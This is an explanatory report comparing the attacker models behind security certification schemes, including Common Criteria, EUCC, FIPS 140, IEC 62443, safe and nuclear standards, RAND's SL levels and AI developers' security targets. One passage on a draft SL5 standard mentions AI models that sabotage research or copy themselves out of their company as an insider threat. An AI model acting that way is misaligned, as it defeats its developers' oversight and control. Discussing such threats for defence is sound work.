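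In the mailing-list discussion, Shapiro also described EAL4 as "nowhere near good enough for serious commercial use today". Adam Shostack replied that businesses did consider it good enough. Shapiro agreed, but said that routine break-ins to such systems were ample evidence that the businesses were wrong. The break-ins show that businesses relying on the certificate learned little from it, but they don't necessarily contradict it, because it didn't cover a Windows machine on the open internet.

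### The US scheme: fixed tests and no EAL

The US scheme has since stopped using EALs. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the National Security Agency runs, accepts a product only if it exactly matches a protection profile that NIAP has approved for that type of product. This is the specification-based approach. The profile includes instructions for checking each requirement, which Common Criteria calls evaluation activities. For example, if a profile requires a router to end an administrator's session after a period of inactivity, the evaluator might have to set several periods and check that the session ends on time each time.

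The 2022 edition of Common Criteria made these practices part of the standard. The new Part 4 explains how to write evaluation activities, and a rule called exact conformance prohibits an evaluation from going beyond the profile. Unlike the strict conformance that BSI requires for passport chips, exact conformance doesn't let a developer add requirements. It doesn't let the developer augment an EAL either, so a company whose router could withstand High attackers can't show it in a NIAP evaluation.

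There is a good case for this system because its verdicts should be repeatable and buyers can compare two certified routers directly. Under the older system, two firewalls at EAL4 could have had quite different security targets. Fixed profiles also address much of Shapiro's first objection, because vendors can no longer choose an undemanding environment. NIAP's profile for operating systems, for instance, includes attackers on the network.

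The drawback is that the evaluator does little open-ended attacking. NIAP's profiles typically include only AVA_VAN.1, at which the evaluator searches public sources for known weaknesses and tests whether any work on the product. Nobody has to search the source code for new kinds of flaws. Vendors also know most of the tests in advance, so they can focus on passing them. The profile's safeguards may in practice stop much stronger attackers, but the certificate doesn't cover those attackers.

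The better approach probably depends on the product. A specialist laboratory can learn something from spending three person-months attacking a chip, which has a limited set of functions, but a similar effort would leave most of an operating system's tens of millions of lines of code unexamined. For software that large, a modest claim that any laboratory can check may be more useful than an ambitious one that depends on which laboratory did the work. A buyer who expects capable attackers will still need other evidence.

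### How far countries accept each other's certificates

Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), governments accept certificates from one another's schemes, so that a vendor doesn't have to repeat an evaluation in every country. The arrangement used to cover certificates up to EAL4. Since its revision in 2014, it has covered two kinds of evaluation:

- evaluations against a collaborative protection profile, which an international working group writes with the support of several governments, and which can use requirements up to EAL4;
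- all other evaluations up to EAL2, with or without flaw remediation.

Suppose a German passport chip has a certificate for EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5, and no collaborative profile covers it. The other members of the arrangement have to recognise the evaluation only up to its EAL2 components, which include AVA_VAN.2. So the certificate covers High attackers in Germany, but Japan and the United States have to recognise it only for Basic attackers, though they can choose to trust the rest. The limit is probably low partly because the higher grades depend so much on the laboratory's skill, which a foreign government can't easily judge.

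European governments went further with a separate agreement under the Senior Officials Group Information Systems Security (SOG-IS). It covers EAL4 in general, and higher levels for smartcards and similar devices and for hardware with security boxes, such as payment terminals. Both groups have detailed common rules for attacking products and scoring the results, so governments have better grounds for trusting a foreign laboratory.

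### The EU's "substantial" and "high" levels

The EU has turned the SOG-IS practice into law. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) set up EUCC, which replaces national Common Criteria schemes for the same products. EUCC is based on the EU Cybersecurity Act of 2019, whose current text requires every member state to recognise the certificates.

The Act allows three assurance levels: "basic", "substantial" and "high". EUCC uses only the upper two and doesn't let manufacturers assess their own products. The Commission defined the levels by AVA_VAN grade and not by EAL:

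| EUCC level | AVA_VAN grades | Attackers in Common Criteria terms | Attackers in the Cybersecurity Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 or 2 | Basic | "actors with limited skills and resources" |
| High | 3, 4 or 5 | Enhanced-Basic, Moderate or High | "actors with significant skills and resources" |

Under the Act, an evaluation at "high" should aim to minimise the risk of "state-of-the-art cyberattacks" by these actors. The evaluator must at least check that the product has no publicly known vulnerabilities, test that its security functions work correctly at the state of the art, and use penetration testing to assess its resistance to skilled attackers. If one of these activities isn't appropriate, the evaluator can substitute another with equivalent effect. A laboratory needs special authorisation to work at this level, and to get it must show that it can judge a product's resistance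 to skilled attackers.

The Act doesn't define "significant", and the grades that EUCC places under "high" differ widely. At AVA_VAN.3, a product can pass with a known flaw that scores 14 points on the general scale. One expert could exploit such a flaw in a month with public information, unlimited access and specialised equipment (6 + 4 + 4 = 14). Most people would say that this expert has significant skills. The word "high" is also misleading, because only AVA_VAN.5 corresponds to High attack potential in Common Criteria. The EUCC label has to show the AVA_VAN grade next to the assurance level, and the grade is the better guide for buyers.

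A certification body can normally issue a certificate at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5 only if the product belongs to one of the two established groups or to a category with a protection profile that the EU has listed for the purpose. In exceptional cases, a national authority can approve a method for a single product. Most operating systems and firewalls will therefore get no higher than AVA_VAN.3, even when their certificates are labelled "high". The restriction seems sensible, because a claim to resist strong attackers means little without an agreed way to test it.

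### The 2026 proposal for a new Cybersecurity Act

On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the Act. The proposal describes attackers at "high" in almost the same way. In the text the Council of the European Union published, the evaluation must still address state-of-the-art attacks by actors with significant skills and resources. That description doesn't mention AI systems, and the proposal doesn't add a level above "high".

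The new framework would change testing in two ways. It would require penetration testing only "where relevant", perhaps because it would also certify the security of whole organisations, for which penetration testing isn't always the right method. This would probably make little difference to EUCC, since the current Act already allows substitutes and the AVA_VAN grades require their own penetration tests. The new framework would also require all evaluation and certification work for the "high" level to take place in the European Economic Area unless a scheme allows otherwise.

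The proposal would also let the EU recognise other countries' certificates, either by its own decision or by agreement with the country concerned. EUCC already provides for such agreements, which should eventually replace the existing ones. Member states can continue their current arrangements for a limited period.

None of this is final. Member states generally welcomed the certification changes but wanted a larger role in the process and questioned some deadlines, according to a progress report from May (Council of the European Union, 2026, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*). They were still changing other parts of the text in early December, when they reportedly dropped a plan to designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks (Kitson, 2026, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security*). Under a provisional timetable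 from April, a European Parliament committee would vote in January 2027 and the full Parliament in March (Tar and Newman, 2026, *EU lawmakers plan early 2027 vote on strengthening cybersecurity framework*). The 2019 Act, as amended, remains in force until a new regulation replaces it.

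## What attacker do the FIPS 140 security levels assume?

In FIPS 140-3, NIST lists hackers, political activists and economic competitors as examples of attackers but doesn't match them to the four levels, so a buyer can't conclude that Level 2 stops a hacker and Level 3 stops a competitor. The examples don't include foreign intelligence services, although nothing rules them out. The standard applies to sensitive but unclassified information, and agencies may instead use modules approved for classified work.

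NIST's aim that an attack should cost more than it pays could define the strongest attacker a module must resist, but no laboratory measures the cost, and the payoff depends on what the buyer is protecting. Suppose an attack on a module costs $200,000 to develop and $5,000 each time it is carried out, and each module protects $20,000. An attacker loses $185,000 by breaking one module but makes a profit by breaking 14. Whether the module meets NIST's aim therefore depends on how many others like it are worth attacking. Political activists may not mind losing money if the attack gets them publicity. NIST leaves these judgements to the agency that uses the module.

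### What each level adds

The last column of this table is an inference from the safeguards at each level. The other columns summarise the requirements of FIPS 140-3, which come from ISO/IEC 19790.

| Level | Physical protection | Authentication | Operating environment | Response to tampering | Attacker it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | production-grade parts | none required | any ordinary computer | none | someone who can't handle the hardware or control the computer |
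| 2 | seals, coatings or locks that show tampering | by role | access controls and an audit log | none, so staff must notice the damage | someone with brief access who wants to avoid notice |
| 3 | hard enclosure or coating | by individual identity | no general-purpose operating system | erases keys when someone opens a cover | a thief or dishonest employee with some tools |
| 4 | complete protective envelope | by identity, with more than one factor | as at Level 3 | erases keys when someone penetrates the envelope | someone who can work on the module unobserved |

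A Level 1 module depends almost entirely on its surroundings for protection. For example, the certificate for the Go Cryptographic Module, a library for Go programs, lists physical security as not applicable (NIST, *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, 2016). An attacker who takes over the operating system can probably read the library's keys from memory, and this would not contradict the certificate.

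The seals on a Level 2 module reveal tampering but don't prevent it, so they help only if staff inspect them. Software can qualify for Level 2 but no higher. NIST proposed that cap in its *Revised DRAFT Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2009), which also dropped a 2007 plan for five security levels.

Under FIPS 140-2, NIST relied on Common Criteria and required an operating system evaluated at EAL2 for Level 2, rising to EAL4 for Level 4. Under FIPS 140-3, the laboratory tests the operating system's controls itself. *FIPS 140-3 Derived Test Requirements (DTR)* (Schaffer, 2020), which contains NIST's changes to the international test methods, requires the tester to configure the controls and then try to read or modify keys, both with and without authorisation.

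At Level 3, the module itself has to keep an intruder away from the keys. Schaffer requires the laboratory to check a coating's hardness at the lowest and highest temperatures intended for operation, storage and distribution, because cold can make the coating brittle and heat can soften it. Some requirements target insiders. For example, if operators enter a key in parts, the module must require at least two parts to rebuild it and must authenticate the operator separately for each.

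Level 4 is for places where nobody guards the module. The *High-level Summary of New/Updated Requirements* (2020), from the testing laboratory atsec, lists the additions at this level, including multi-factor authentication and protection against fault induction. In fault induction, an attacker disturbs a chip, for example with a voltage spike, to make it malfunction. FIPS 140-3 has dropped the formal model of the module that FIPS 140-2 required at Level 4.

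According to ICMC's *Intro to FIPS 140-2* (2015), a module gets a separate level in each of 11 areas, and the overall level on its certificate is the lowest of these. A module with Level 4 physical security can therefore be Level 3 overall. The certificate also lists such exceptions, so a buyer worried about theft should check it for the physical security level.

### What "very high probability" means at Level 4

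Of the two versions of FIPS 140, FIPS 140-2 has the wording closest to a promise about attackers. *FIPS 140-2 Levels Explained*, a support page from the encrypted-drive maker DataLocker, reproduces it. Penetration of the enclosure from any direction has "a very high probability of being detected", and when the module detects it, it immediately erases all its unencrypted keys.

The envelope might be a flexible sheet printed with a winding pattern of fine wires. A drill that goes through the sheet breaks a wire or connects two of them, and a circuit inside erases the keys. Under FIPS 140-2, the envelope must also detect cutting, milling, grinding and dissolving. If the module is a single chip, the standard instead requires a hard coating, and prying it off or dissolving it must be likely to seriously damage the chip.

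The laboratory checks both the barrier and the erasure. To test the erase command, Schaffer requires the tester to run it and then attempt cryptographic operations with each key that was in the module. The tester must also verify that the erasure finishes before an attacker could get the keys. A Level 3 module needs either sensors that shut it down or erase its keys in response to heat, cold and abnormal voltage, or tests showing that it fails safely under those conditions. A Level 4 module must have the sensors.

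The standard doesn't attach a number to "very high probability", and laboratory tests could hardly establish one, so the phrase is better read as an instruction to designers than as a measured detection rate. If a tester drilled into ten modules at random points and all ten erased their keys, the true rate of missed penetrations could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). Showing at the same confidence that the module detects at least 99% of penetrations would take 299 attempts without a miss. Even that result would apply only to random drilling, whereas a real attacker can buy several modules, learn where the sensors are and choose the weakest spot.

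### How a laboratory validates a module

FIPS 140 laboratories check a module against a list of required assertions about it. Most assertions come with evidence that the vendor must supply and steps that the tester must carry out. By atsec's count, FIPS 140-3 has 366 test steps at Level 1, 454 at Level 2, 480 at Level 3 and 501 at Level 4. Level 4 has 135 more steps than Level 1, and 63 of those concern physical security. The higher levels therefore cover an attacker who has the module in hand in much more detail than one who sends it malicious input over a network.

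In some steps, the laboratory tries to break a rule, such as by using a role before anyone has set the module up. In many others, it checks that the vendor's documents describe a safeguard and that the module matches them. Schaffer requires the laboratory to describe its methods and results, not just answer yes or no.

No step gives the tester time to attack the module in any way that seems promising, as a Common Criteria evaluator does at the higher grades. In the closest equivalent, the vendor lists the publicly recorded vulnerabilities associated with the module, and the tester checks that each one is either irrelevant to security or suitably mitigated. FIPS 140-3 also requires vendors of software and firmware to run automated security diagnostic tools, which may find some unreported flaws. But a module can still pass with an easily exploited flaw if no listed step exposes it and nobody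 has reported it. Researchers have found serious flaws in validated modules.

The fixed list has advantages. ISO/IEC developed the test methods to give "a high degree of objectivity" and consistent results across laboratories. The list also makes the laboratories' reports easier to review, which matters for a small program. In *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process*, a talk from a testing laboratory, Lawlor (2025) describes the process as highly prescriptive and puts the program's staff at about 15 people. The staff check each laboratory's report but don't repeat its tests. NIST (2026) says the program "validates third-party assertions" that modules meet the requirements.

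### Power use, timing and "other attacks"

A non-invasive attack gets secrets out of a module without opening it. The power a chip draws, or the time it takes, can vary slightly with the key it is using, so someone who records enough operations may be able to work out the key. The equipment needed can be modest, so readers might expect a standard meant to stop economic competitors to require a defence.

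NIST describes the non-invasive requirements as the one major change in FIPS 140-3, but they require little. According to atsec, the vendor must document any countermeasures the module has, and the laboratory tests them only at Levels 3 and 4. Non-invasive security accounts for four of the 501 test steps at Level 4.

Even those tests need an agreed measure of how much leakage is too much. NIST reserves a separate document for such measures. *FIPS 140-3 Standards*, from NIST, lists that document as published in March 2020, with a revision drafted in August 2021 that was still a draft in November 2025. NIST's guidance has been to put countermeasures against power and timing attacks under "mitigation of other attacks" until the leakage measures exist.

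That category is largely voluntary. A vendor who claims that the module mitigates an attack not covered elsewhere must name the attack and describe the defence. At Level 4 the vendor must also document how it tested the defence, but a vendor who makes no claim has nothing to document or test. A Level 4 module could therefore leak its key through its power consumption without contradicting its certificate. A laboratory evaluating a smartcard at AVA_VAN.5 must consider this kind of attack, because it is in ENISA's catalogue. For a buyer who expects attackers with physical access, this is probably the most important difference between the two schemes.

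### The same algorithms at every level

The cryptographic techniques are identical at all four levels, according to the 2025 edition of ISO/IEC 19790. Only the protection around them changes. Every module must use NIST-approved algorithms, and laboratories check that it implements them correctly. If someone found a fast way to break an approved algorithm, Level 4 modules that use it would be no safer than Level 1 modules.

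FIPS 140 thus relies on NIST to judge which attacks on the mathematics are feasible, and NIST revises that judgement. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's plan to replace algorithms that a large quantum computer could break. *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the plan deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography after 2030 at every approved key size.

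Validated products are slow to adopt the post-quantum replacement algorithms. Hurst (2026) collected 854 FIPS 140-3 validation records in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* and found that only 23 covered ML-KEM or ML-DSA, two of those algorithms. The widely used OpenSSL library shipped both in April 2025, but a certificate for its cryptographic module came only 19 months later.

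The algorithms also depend on keys that are hard to guess. The Go module's certificate includes a caveat that there is no assurance of the strength of keys loaded from outside the module. An attacker who can guess such a key doesn't need to defeat anything the laboratory tested.

### Probing a chip under both schemes

Suppose a thief wants to read a secret key by placing fine needles on a chip's internal wiring. One target is a bank's encryption device with a FIPS 140 Level 4 certificate, and the other is a passport chip certified at AVA_VAN.5.

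The bank's certificate certifies that the device's chip sits inside a protective envelope, and that the device erased its keys when the laboratory tested its response to tampering. Such devices usually have a battery that keeps the sensors working after a thief unplugs the device. The certificate doesn't specify how much time or what equipment a skilled team would need to get past the sensors. The device should have failed if the tester had got through the envelope without setting off the erasure, regardless of what the method cost. The certificate doesn't help predict whether an attack that none of the listed tests covers would work, even a cheap one.

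The passport chip has power only when it is near a reader, so it can't erase anything while the thief is grinding it down, and its certificate doesn't guarantee that it will. The certificate means that evaluators looked for the lowest-scoring successful attack and found none below 31 points on the smartcard scale. Probing may still have worked in the laboratory. Suppose that an expert (5 points) needed more than a month (5), restricted information (2), between 10 and 30 chips (1) and bespoke equipment (5) to find the attack, for a total of 18. Another expert (4) could then repeat it within a week (4) on one chip with bespoke equipment (6), which adds 14. The total is 32, so the chip passes even though the evaluators know a way to read its key. If someone proficient but not expert could repeat the attack, the total would be 30 and the chip would fail.

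Neither certificate can replace the other. The bank's certificate is more useful for learning what happens when a thief drills into the case, while the chip's is more useful for estimating how much effort it would take to steal the key, because it covers every method the evaluators could think of and sets a minimum for that effort.

### The retirement of FIPS 140-2 and the 2025 edition

FIPS 140-2 certificates moved to the validation program's Historical list on 21 September 2026 (Ivezic, 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*). NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* explains that agencies can keep using these modules in existing systems, but new systems need a FIPS 140-3 module. Agencies can't use an unvalidated module instead, because NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* treats data encrypted with unvalidated cryptography as unprotected. The move to the Historical list followed a timetable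 set years in advance, so it isn't evidence that anyone has broken the older modules.

FIPS 140-3 still appears to use the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 19790. ISO and IEC published new editions of the requirements and the test methods in early 2025 (atsec's *Exciting News*, 2025). INCITS, a US standards committee, issued the ISO/IEC requirements unchanged as a US edition in October 2025, but this didn't change what FIPS 140 laboratories test. In November 2025, NIST's list of standards still named the 2012 requirements and the 2017 test methods. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements*, which records changes to the program's guidance up to 20 November 2026, doesn't mention a switch to the new editions.

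Under FIPS 140-3, the latest edition of the ISO/IEC documents applies. Read literally, that would have brought in the 2025 edition automatically, but in practice the program has to prepare first. atsec's *Highlights from ICMC 2025* (2025) reports a talk by Carolyn French, the lead editor of the new requirements, on the areas where laboratories will need further guidance from the program.

The 2025 edition could eventually strengthen the claim about non-invasive attacks. Its annex on test measures now includes ISO/IEC 17825, an international standard for testing defences against these attacks. But NIST can replace that annex with its own document, so adopting the new edition wouldn't by itself require laboratories to use those tests.

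## Does any scheme claim resistance beyond the best-resourced human attackers?

Neither Common Criteria nor FIPS 140 claims resistance beyond the best-resourced human attackers. The strongest Common Criteria claim doesn't cover anything Beyond High, and the attackers that NIST lists in FIPS 140-3 are ordinary human ones. Other schemes might make such a claim, and the most likely places to find one are industries that face very strong attackers and areas of cryptography whose proofs don't mention human beings.

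To claim resistance beyond the best-resourced human attackers, a scheme would have to certify products against a superhuman attacker, such as a future AI system that can find or carry out attacks no human team could. A top level with no stated upper limit isn't enough. The EU's "high" level, for instance, sets no maximum on the attackers' "significant skills and resources", but nobody tests products against unlimited skill.

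### Chips, factories and cars

PSA Certified, a scheme for the chips in connected devices, is unusually open about attacks it doesn't cover. Its highest level is 4, but the catalogue of attack methods it gives its laboratories includes examples ranging "from below level 2 to above level 4" (PSA Certified, 2024). Laboratories score attacks in two phases, as they do for smartcards, and each evaluation has a fixed length.

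IEC 62443 is a series of standards for industrial control systems, such as those that run power grids and chemical plants. According to the IEC, which co-develops the series, its four security levels match countermeasures to the strength of a potential adversary. The lecture slides *ISA/IEC 62443* reproduce the definitions. Level 2 is for attackers with simple means, few resources and generic skills. Level 4 is for highly motivated attackers with sophisticated means, "extended resources" and skills specific to control systems.

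The definition doesn't quantify "extended" in people, months or money. In a table for customers, Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard* interprets Level 4 as a nation state running a campaign with multi-disciplinary teams, which would still be a human attacker. This is a vendor's interpretation, and the definition doesn't mention states.

A system reaches a level by meeting a list of requirements, much as a module does under FIPS 140. The IEC sorts the requirements into seven areas, including authentication, data confidentiality and response to events, and a part of a plant can have a different level in each. One of the IEC's examples is (3,3,3,1,2,1,3), with one number for each area. A buyer who hears that a system is "Level 4" should therefore ask for all seven numbers. If old equipment can't meet a requirement, the owner can use a compensating countermeasure instead.

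Carmakers use ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 standard, to rate how feasible an attack is. One of its suggested methods adds up points much as the general Common Criteria tables do, and an attack that scores 25 or more gets the lowest feasibility rating, "very low". The carmaker combines this rating with the harm the attack could do to get a risk value from 1 to 5. In the standard's example matrix, an attack with severe consequences and very low feasibility gets a 2. The carmaker then decides whether to reduce the risk or accept it, so it doesn't claim to resist every attack that scores below 25. Its analysis also includes the attacks that Common Criteria leaves outside its claim, but mostly as risks it can accept.

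### Safes: tools and minutes

Safe ratings are older than computer security and more explicit about their limits. In the United States, the testing company UL rates a safe by the tools its testers use and how long the safe resists them. A TL-15 safe resists hand tools, drills and grinders for 15 minutes. A safe with the top rating, TXTL-60x6, resists tools, torches and explosives for 60 minutes on all six sides. These times include only the minutes when testers are working on the safe.

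The European standard EN 1143-1 turns tools and time into one score. For an attack with a single tool, the formula is

*R = B + c × t*

where *B* is a fixed value for having the tool, *c* is a value per minute of using it, and *t* is the time in minutes. If a tool has a fixed value of 20 and counts for 10 a minute, a break-in that takes 10 minutes scores 120, which is what grade III requires for complete access to the safe.

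This resembles attack potential, except that safe testers time an actual break-in, whereas a Common Criteria evaluator may have to extrapolate. Burglars can still get into a rated safe, so the owner uses the rating, along with an alarm, to work out how soon guards need to arrive. No rating guarantees that much time against a burglar who works faster than the testers, and one who works twice as fast leaves the guards half as long.

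### Nuclear plants and enemy states

US nuclear power plants have to defend against a "design basis threat". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule* defines this as a general description of the attackers that a site's protection must withstand. The Commission, which licenses the plants, reviews the description regularly and tests sites against it with mock assaults. The description is an official limit on the attackers covered, though it isn't a product certificate.

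The current version dates largely from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), which followed the attacks of September 11, 2001. The attackers it covers are willing to kill and be killed. They may have help from an employee, bring a bomb by land or water, use cyberattacks, and enter in several groups at different points. The Commission keeps their number and exact weapons secret, and can update those details without changing the rule.

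Even a limit on the number of attackers that is based on a real attack depends on what counts as one attack. Some members of the public wanted the number to be at least 19, as on September 11. The Commission disagreed, and pointed out that one US government report had counted the events of that day as four separate hijackings, while the FBI had counted them as a single act by four teams.

The Commission set the limit at the largest adversary it believes private security forces can reasonably defend against. It would expect guards facing a stronger force to keep responding, with less and less effect, while the authorities sent help. Campaigners sued because the description of the adversary left out attacks from the air. The court accepted the Commission's limit, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Public Citizen v. NRC*.

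Under a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule, 10 CFR 50.13, *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*, plants do not have to build in protection against attacks or sabotage by a foreign enemy, whether a government or someone else. The Commission adopted the rule in 1967, when people worried that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida. The Commission's *Attacks and destructive acts* repeats the exclusion in the new licensing rules for advanced reactors.

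The two limits don't coincide. The design basis threat describes what attackers can do, whoever sent them, so a plant should be able to stop a small foreign team with ordinary weapons. A criminal gang with heavier weapons could exceed the design basis threat without being an enemy of the United States.

In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed changes that would keep the design basis threat but ask less of some plants. Under its *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a reactor would be exempt from the rest of the main physical security rule if its owner showed that the attackers in the design basis threat couldn't cause a release above set radiation doses, even with no guards or operators responding. The Commission would also replace "high assurance" with "reasonable assurance", which it has considered equivalent since 2016. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear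 Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) warns that owners could dramatically weaken their protection against terrorists. An exempt reactor might have no armed force on site to resist attackers stronger than the design basis threat, so the accuracy of the Commission's description of attackers would matter more.

### RAND's levels for AI companies

The top tier of a framework from RAND, a US research organisation, includes the most capable states, but the framework isn't a certification scheme. RAND published it in 2024 for protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same scale to research know-how, and cautions that its benchmarks are not "a complete standard or a comprehensive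 compliance regime".

RAND defines five classes of attacker and a security level, SL1 to SL5, for each.

| Level | Attacker's people | Time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | one person with some security expertise | several days | up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | one broadly capable professional | several weeks | up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources but better access | several months | up to $1 million |
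| SL4 | 100 people from several professions, with state support | a year | up to $10 million |
| SL5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, with state support | years | up to $1 billion |

The top Common Criteria grade is low by these definitions. A criminal group from the SL3 row could have ten experts in the same field (6 points) spend four months (13) on a product, using specialised equipment (4) and documents obtained under a non-disclosure agreement (3). If the group can get as many copies of the product as it needs, the attack scores 26 on the general scale, which is Beyond High. Outside the stricter smartcard tables, a certificate at AVA_VAN.5 doesn't cover this attack, and RAND defines two stronger classes of attacker.

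RAND is also less confident about SL5, the highest level it defines. It says an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most standard operations by leading state groups, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have drafted requirements for that top level in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, so that AI companies could reach it by 2028 or 2029. The main attacker they consider is RAND's strongest class. They also include AI models that sabotage research or copy themselves out of the company, as a kind of insider threat. This first draft has no measures aimed specifically at such models, because they think the defences against states largely overlap with the ones needed here. This seems plausible for an AI about as capable as a state's own team, but it gives no grounds for confidence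 against a more capable one.

The draft also shows that a product certificate can contribute little against these attackers. Thiergart and colleagues require at least FIPS 140-3 Level 3 for the devices that encrypt traffic between sites, although certification at that level includes no claim of resistance to any state. They add a second encryptor from another supplier, but still leave open whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against these attackers.

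They also want a physical limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, a measure that depends much less on the attacker's skill. If the weights take up a terabyte and the link carries a megabit per second, sending them out takes about 93 days. The attacker could still look for another way to get them out, or steal something smaller. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a valuable research insight can leak through a short conversation.

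*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that SL5 requires measures far beyond what private firms can provide, and that companies lack the incentive to pay for them because much of the benefit goes to society. Nuclear plants raise the same question of how much a private company can do. The Commission has separated the reactor owner's job from the government's, though it declines to define the boundary exactly, while AI developers have mostly decided for themselves where their responsibility ends.

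### Which attackers AI developers leave out

In its 2025 policy, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said it would meet its ASL-3 Security Standard if it was "highly protected against non-state attackers" who wanted to steal model weights. The standard covered hacktivists, criminal groups, corporate spies and state programmes that used only broad, untargeted techniques. Until May 2025, the only insiders it explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones compromised by a state. Anthropic then narrowed the standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so an engineer working secretly for a foreign government was outside it even without much skill.

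Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. It centers on risk reports and a safety roadmap and covers the ASLs in an appendix of notes, so the 2025 wording may no longer describe the company's target.

According to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) sets a "Security Level 2+" for misuse risks, which is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state actors. The commentary criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

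These are targets that companies set for themselves, not findings by an evaluator. The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that leading AI companies' actual security is roughly at RAND's SL3, which isn't meant to stop nation states. The estimate isn't based on an audit, but it is consistent with the attackers the companies chose to defend against.

### The top tiers compared

| Scheme | Top tier | Its attacker | What lies above |
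|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | AVA_VAN.5 | "High" attack potential | Beyond High, which no grade covers |
| FIPS 140-3 | Level 4 | none named for the level; for the whole standard, "hackers, political activists, and economic competitors" | no higher level |
| PSA Certified | Level 4 | set by an attack score | attacks "above level 4", with examples |
| IEC 62443 | Security Level 4 | "sophisticated means with extended resources" | no higher level |
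| ISO/SAE 21434 | "very low" feasibility | anyone able to make a very high effort | nothing, but the carmaker may accept the risk |
| UL burglary ratings | TXTL-60x6 | testers with tools, torches and explosives for 60 minutes | longer attacks, left to alarms and guards |
| US nuclear rule | design basis threat | the "largest adversary" private guards can reasonably face | stronger forces, left partly to the state |
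| RAND levels (not certification) | SL5 | "top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions" | no higher level |
| Anthropic, 2025 (not certification) | ASL-3 | "non-state attackers" | most state operations, sophisticated insiders |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 (not certification) | Security Level 2+ | insiders and well-resourced non-state actors | state attackers |

The last two rows give the tiers the companies set as targets, not the highest tiers they have discussed. None of the ten attackers is superhuman. The better challenges to the claim come from mathematics.

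### Cryptographic strength

NIST gives the algorithms it approves a security strength in bits. A strength of *n* bits means the best known way to break the algorithm takes about 2ⁿ operations. This is a bound on computation, so it is the same whether the attacker is a student, a state or an AI.

Greater intelligence doesn't help an attacker who has to try keys one by one. With a 128-bit key, a billion machines that each tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 5,400 years on average to find the right one. With a 256-bit key, the search would also take too much energy, because physics sets a minimum on the energy a conventional computer uses each time it erases a bit. Even at the temperature of deep space, erasing one bit for each of the 2²⁵⁶ keys would take about 3 × 10⁵⁴ joules, as much as 25 billion stars like the Sun give off in their lifetimes.

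A strength estimate based on the best known attack can fail when someone finds a better one. In 2022 NIST was considering an encryption method called SIKE, and its designers estimated that breaking the smallest version would take about as much work as breaking a 128-bit cipher, or near 2¹²⁸ operations. That July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke it in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor, which is roughly 2⁴³ processor cycles. The attack relied on a theorem published in 1997, 25 years before anyone applied it to SIKE.

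A strength level therefore covers attackers with any amount of hardware up to the limit, provided they use published methods. A superhuman attacker might, by definition, find others. Older algorithms have survived far more scrutiny than SIKE had, which is a good reason to trust them more but doesn't prove that they are secure.

### Quantum key distribution

Some cryptography doesn't need that assumption. In a one-time pad, the sender combines a message with a random key of the same length and never uses the key again. The encrypted text then gives the attacker no information about the message beyond its length:

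*P(message | encrypted text) = P(message)*

Every message of that length remains exactly as likely as before, so no algorithm can do better than guessing. However, it is difficult to get such long keys to both people in secret.

Quantum key distribution (QKD) does this with light. In the oldest version, the sender encodes each random bit in a single photon, using one of two settings chosen at random. The receiver measures each photon with a randomly chosen setting. They then announce their settings, keep the bits for which these matched, and compare a sample. An eavesdropper who measures the photons on the way has to guess the settings too, and a wrong guess disturbs the photon. Intercepting every photon causes errors in a quarter of the sampled bits.

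From the error rate *Q*, the two sides can work out how much an eavesdropper might have learned, and they shorten the key to remove it. In the ideal case, the fraction they can keep is

*r = 1 − 2h(Q)*, where *h(Q) = −Q log₂ Q − (1 − Q) log₂(1 − Q)*.

At an error rate of 5%, the two sides keep about 43% of the bits, and at 11% they have to give up. The proof limits what the eavesdropper can know, even with unlimited computing power and any future algorithm. But it assumes that quantum mechanics is right, that the two sides can authenticate their ordinary messages to each other, and that the equipment behaves as the proof describes.

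Real equipment hasn't always done so. In 2010 Lars Lydersen, Vadim Makarov and colleagues showed that bright light stopped the detectors in two commercial systems from counting single photons and let an attacker control what they registered. With parts that anyone could buy, an eavesdropper could use this to learn the whole key without raising the error rate, even though the physics in the proof was correct.

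Certification evaluates the equipment, and it again rates attackers on the human scale. ETSI, a European standards institute, published a Common Criteria protection profile for QKD devices in 2023. The profile requires AVA_VAN.5, so a certificate based on it covers attackers only up to High attack potential, even though the protocol inside the device has a security proof against attackers with unlimited computing power.

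### Formal proofs

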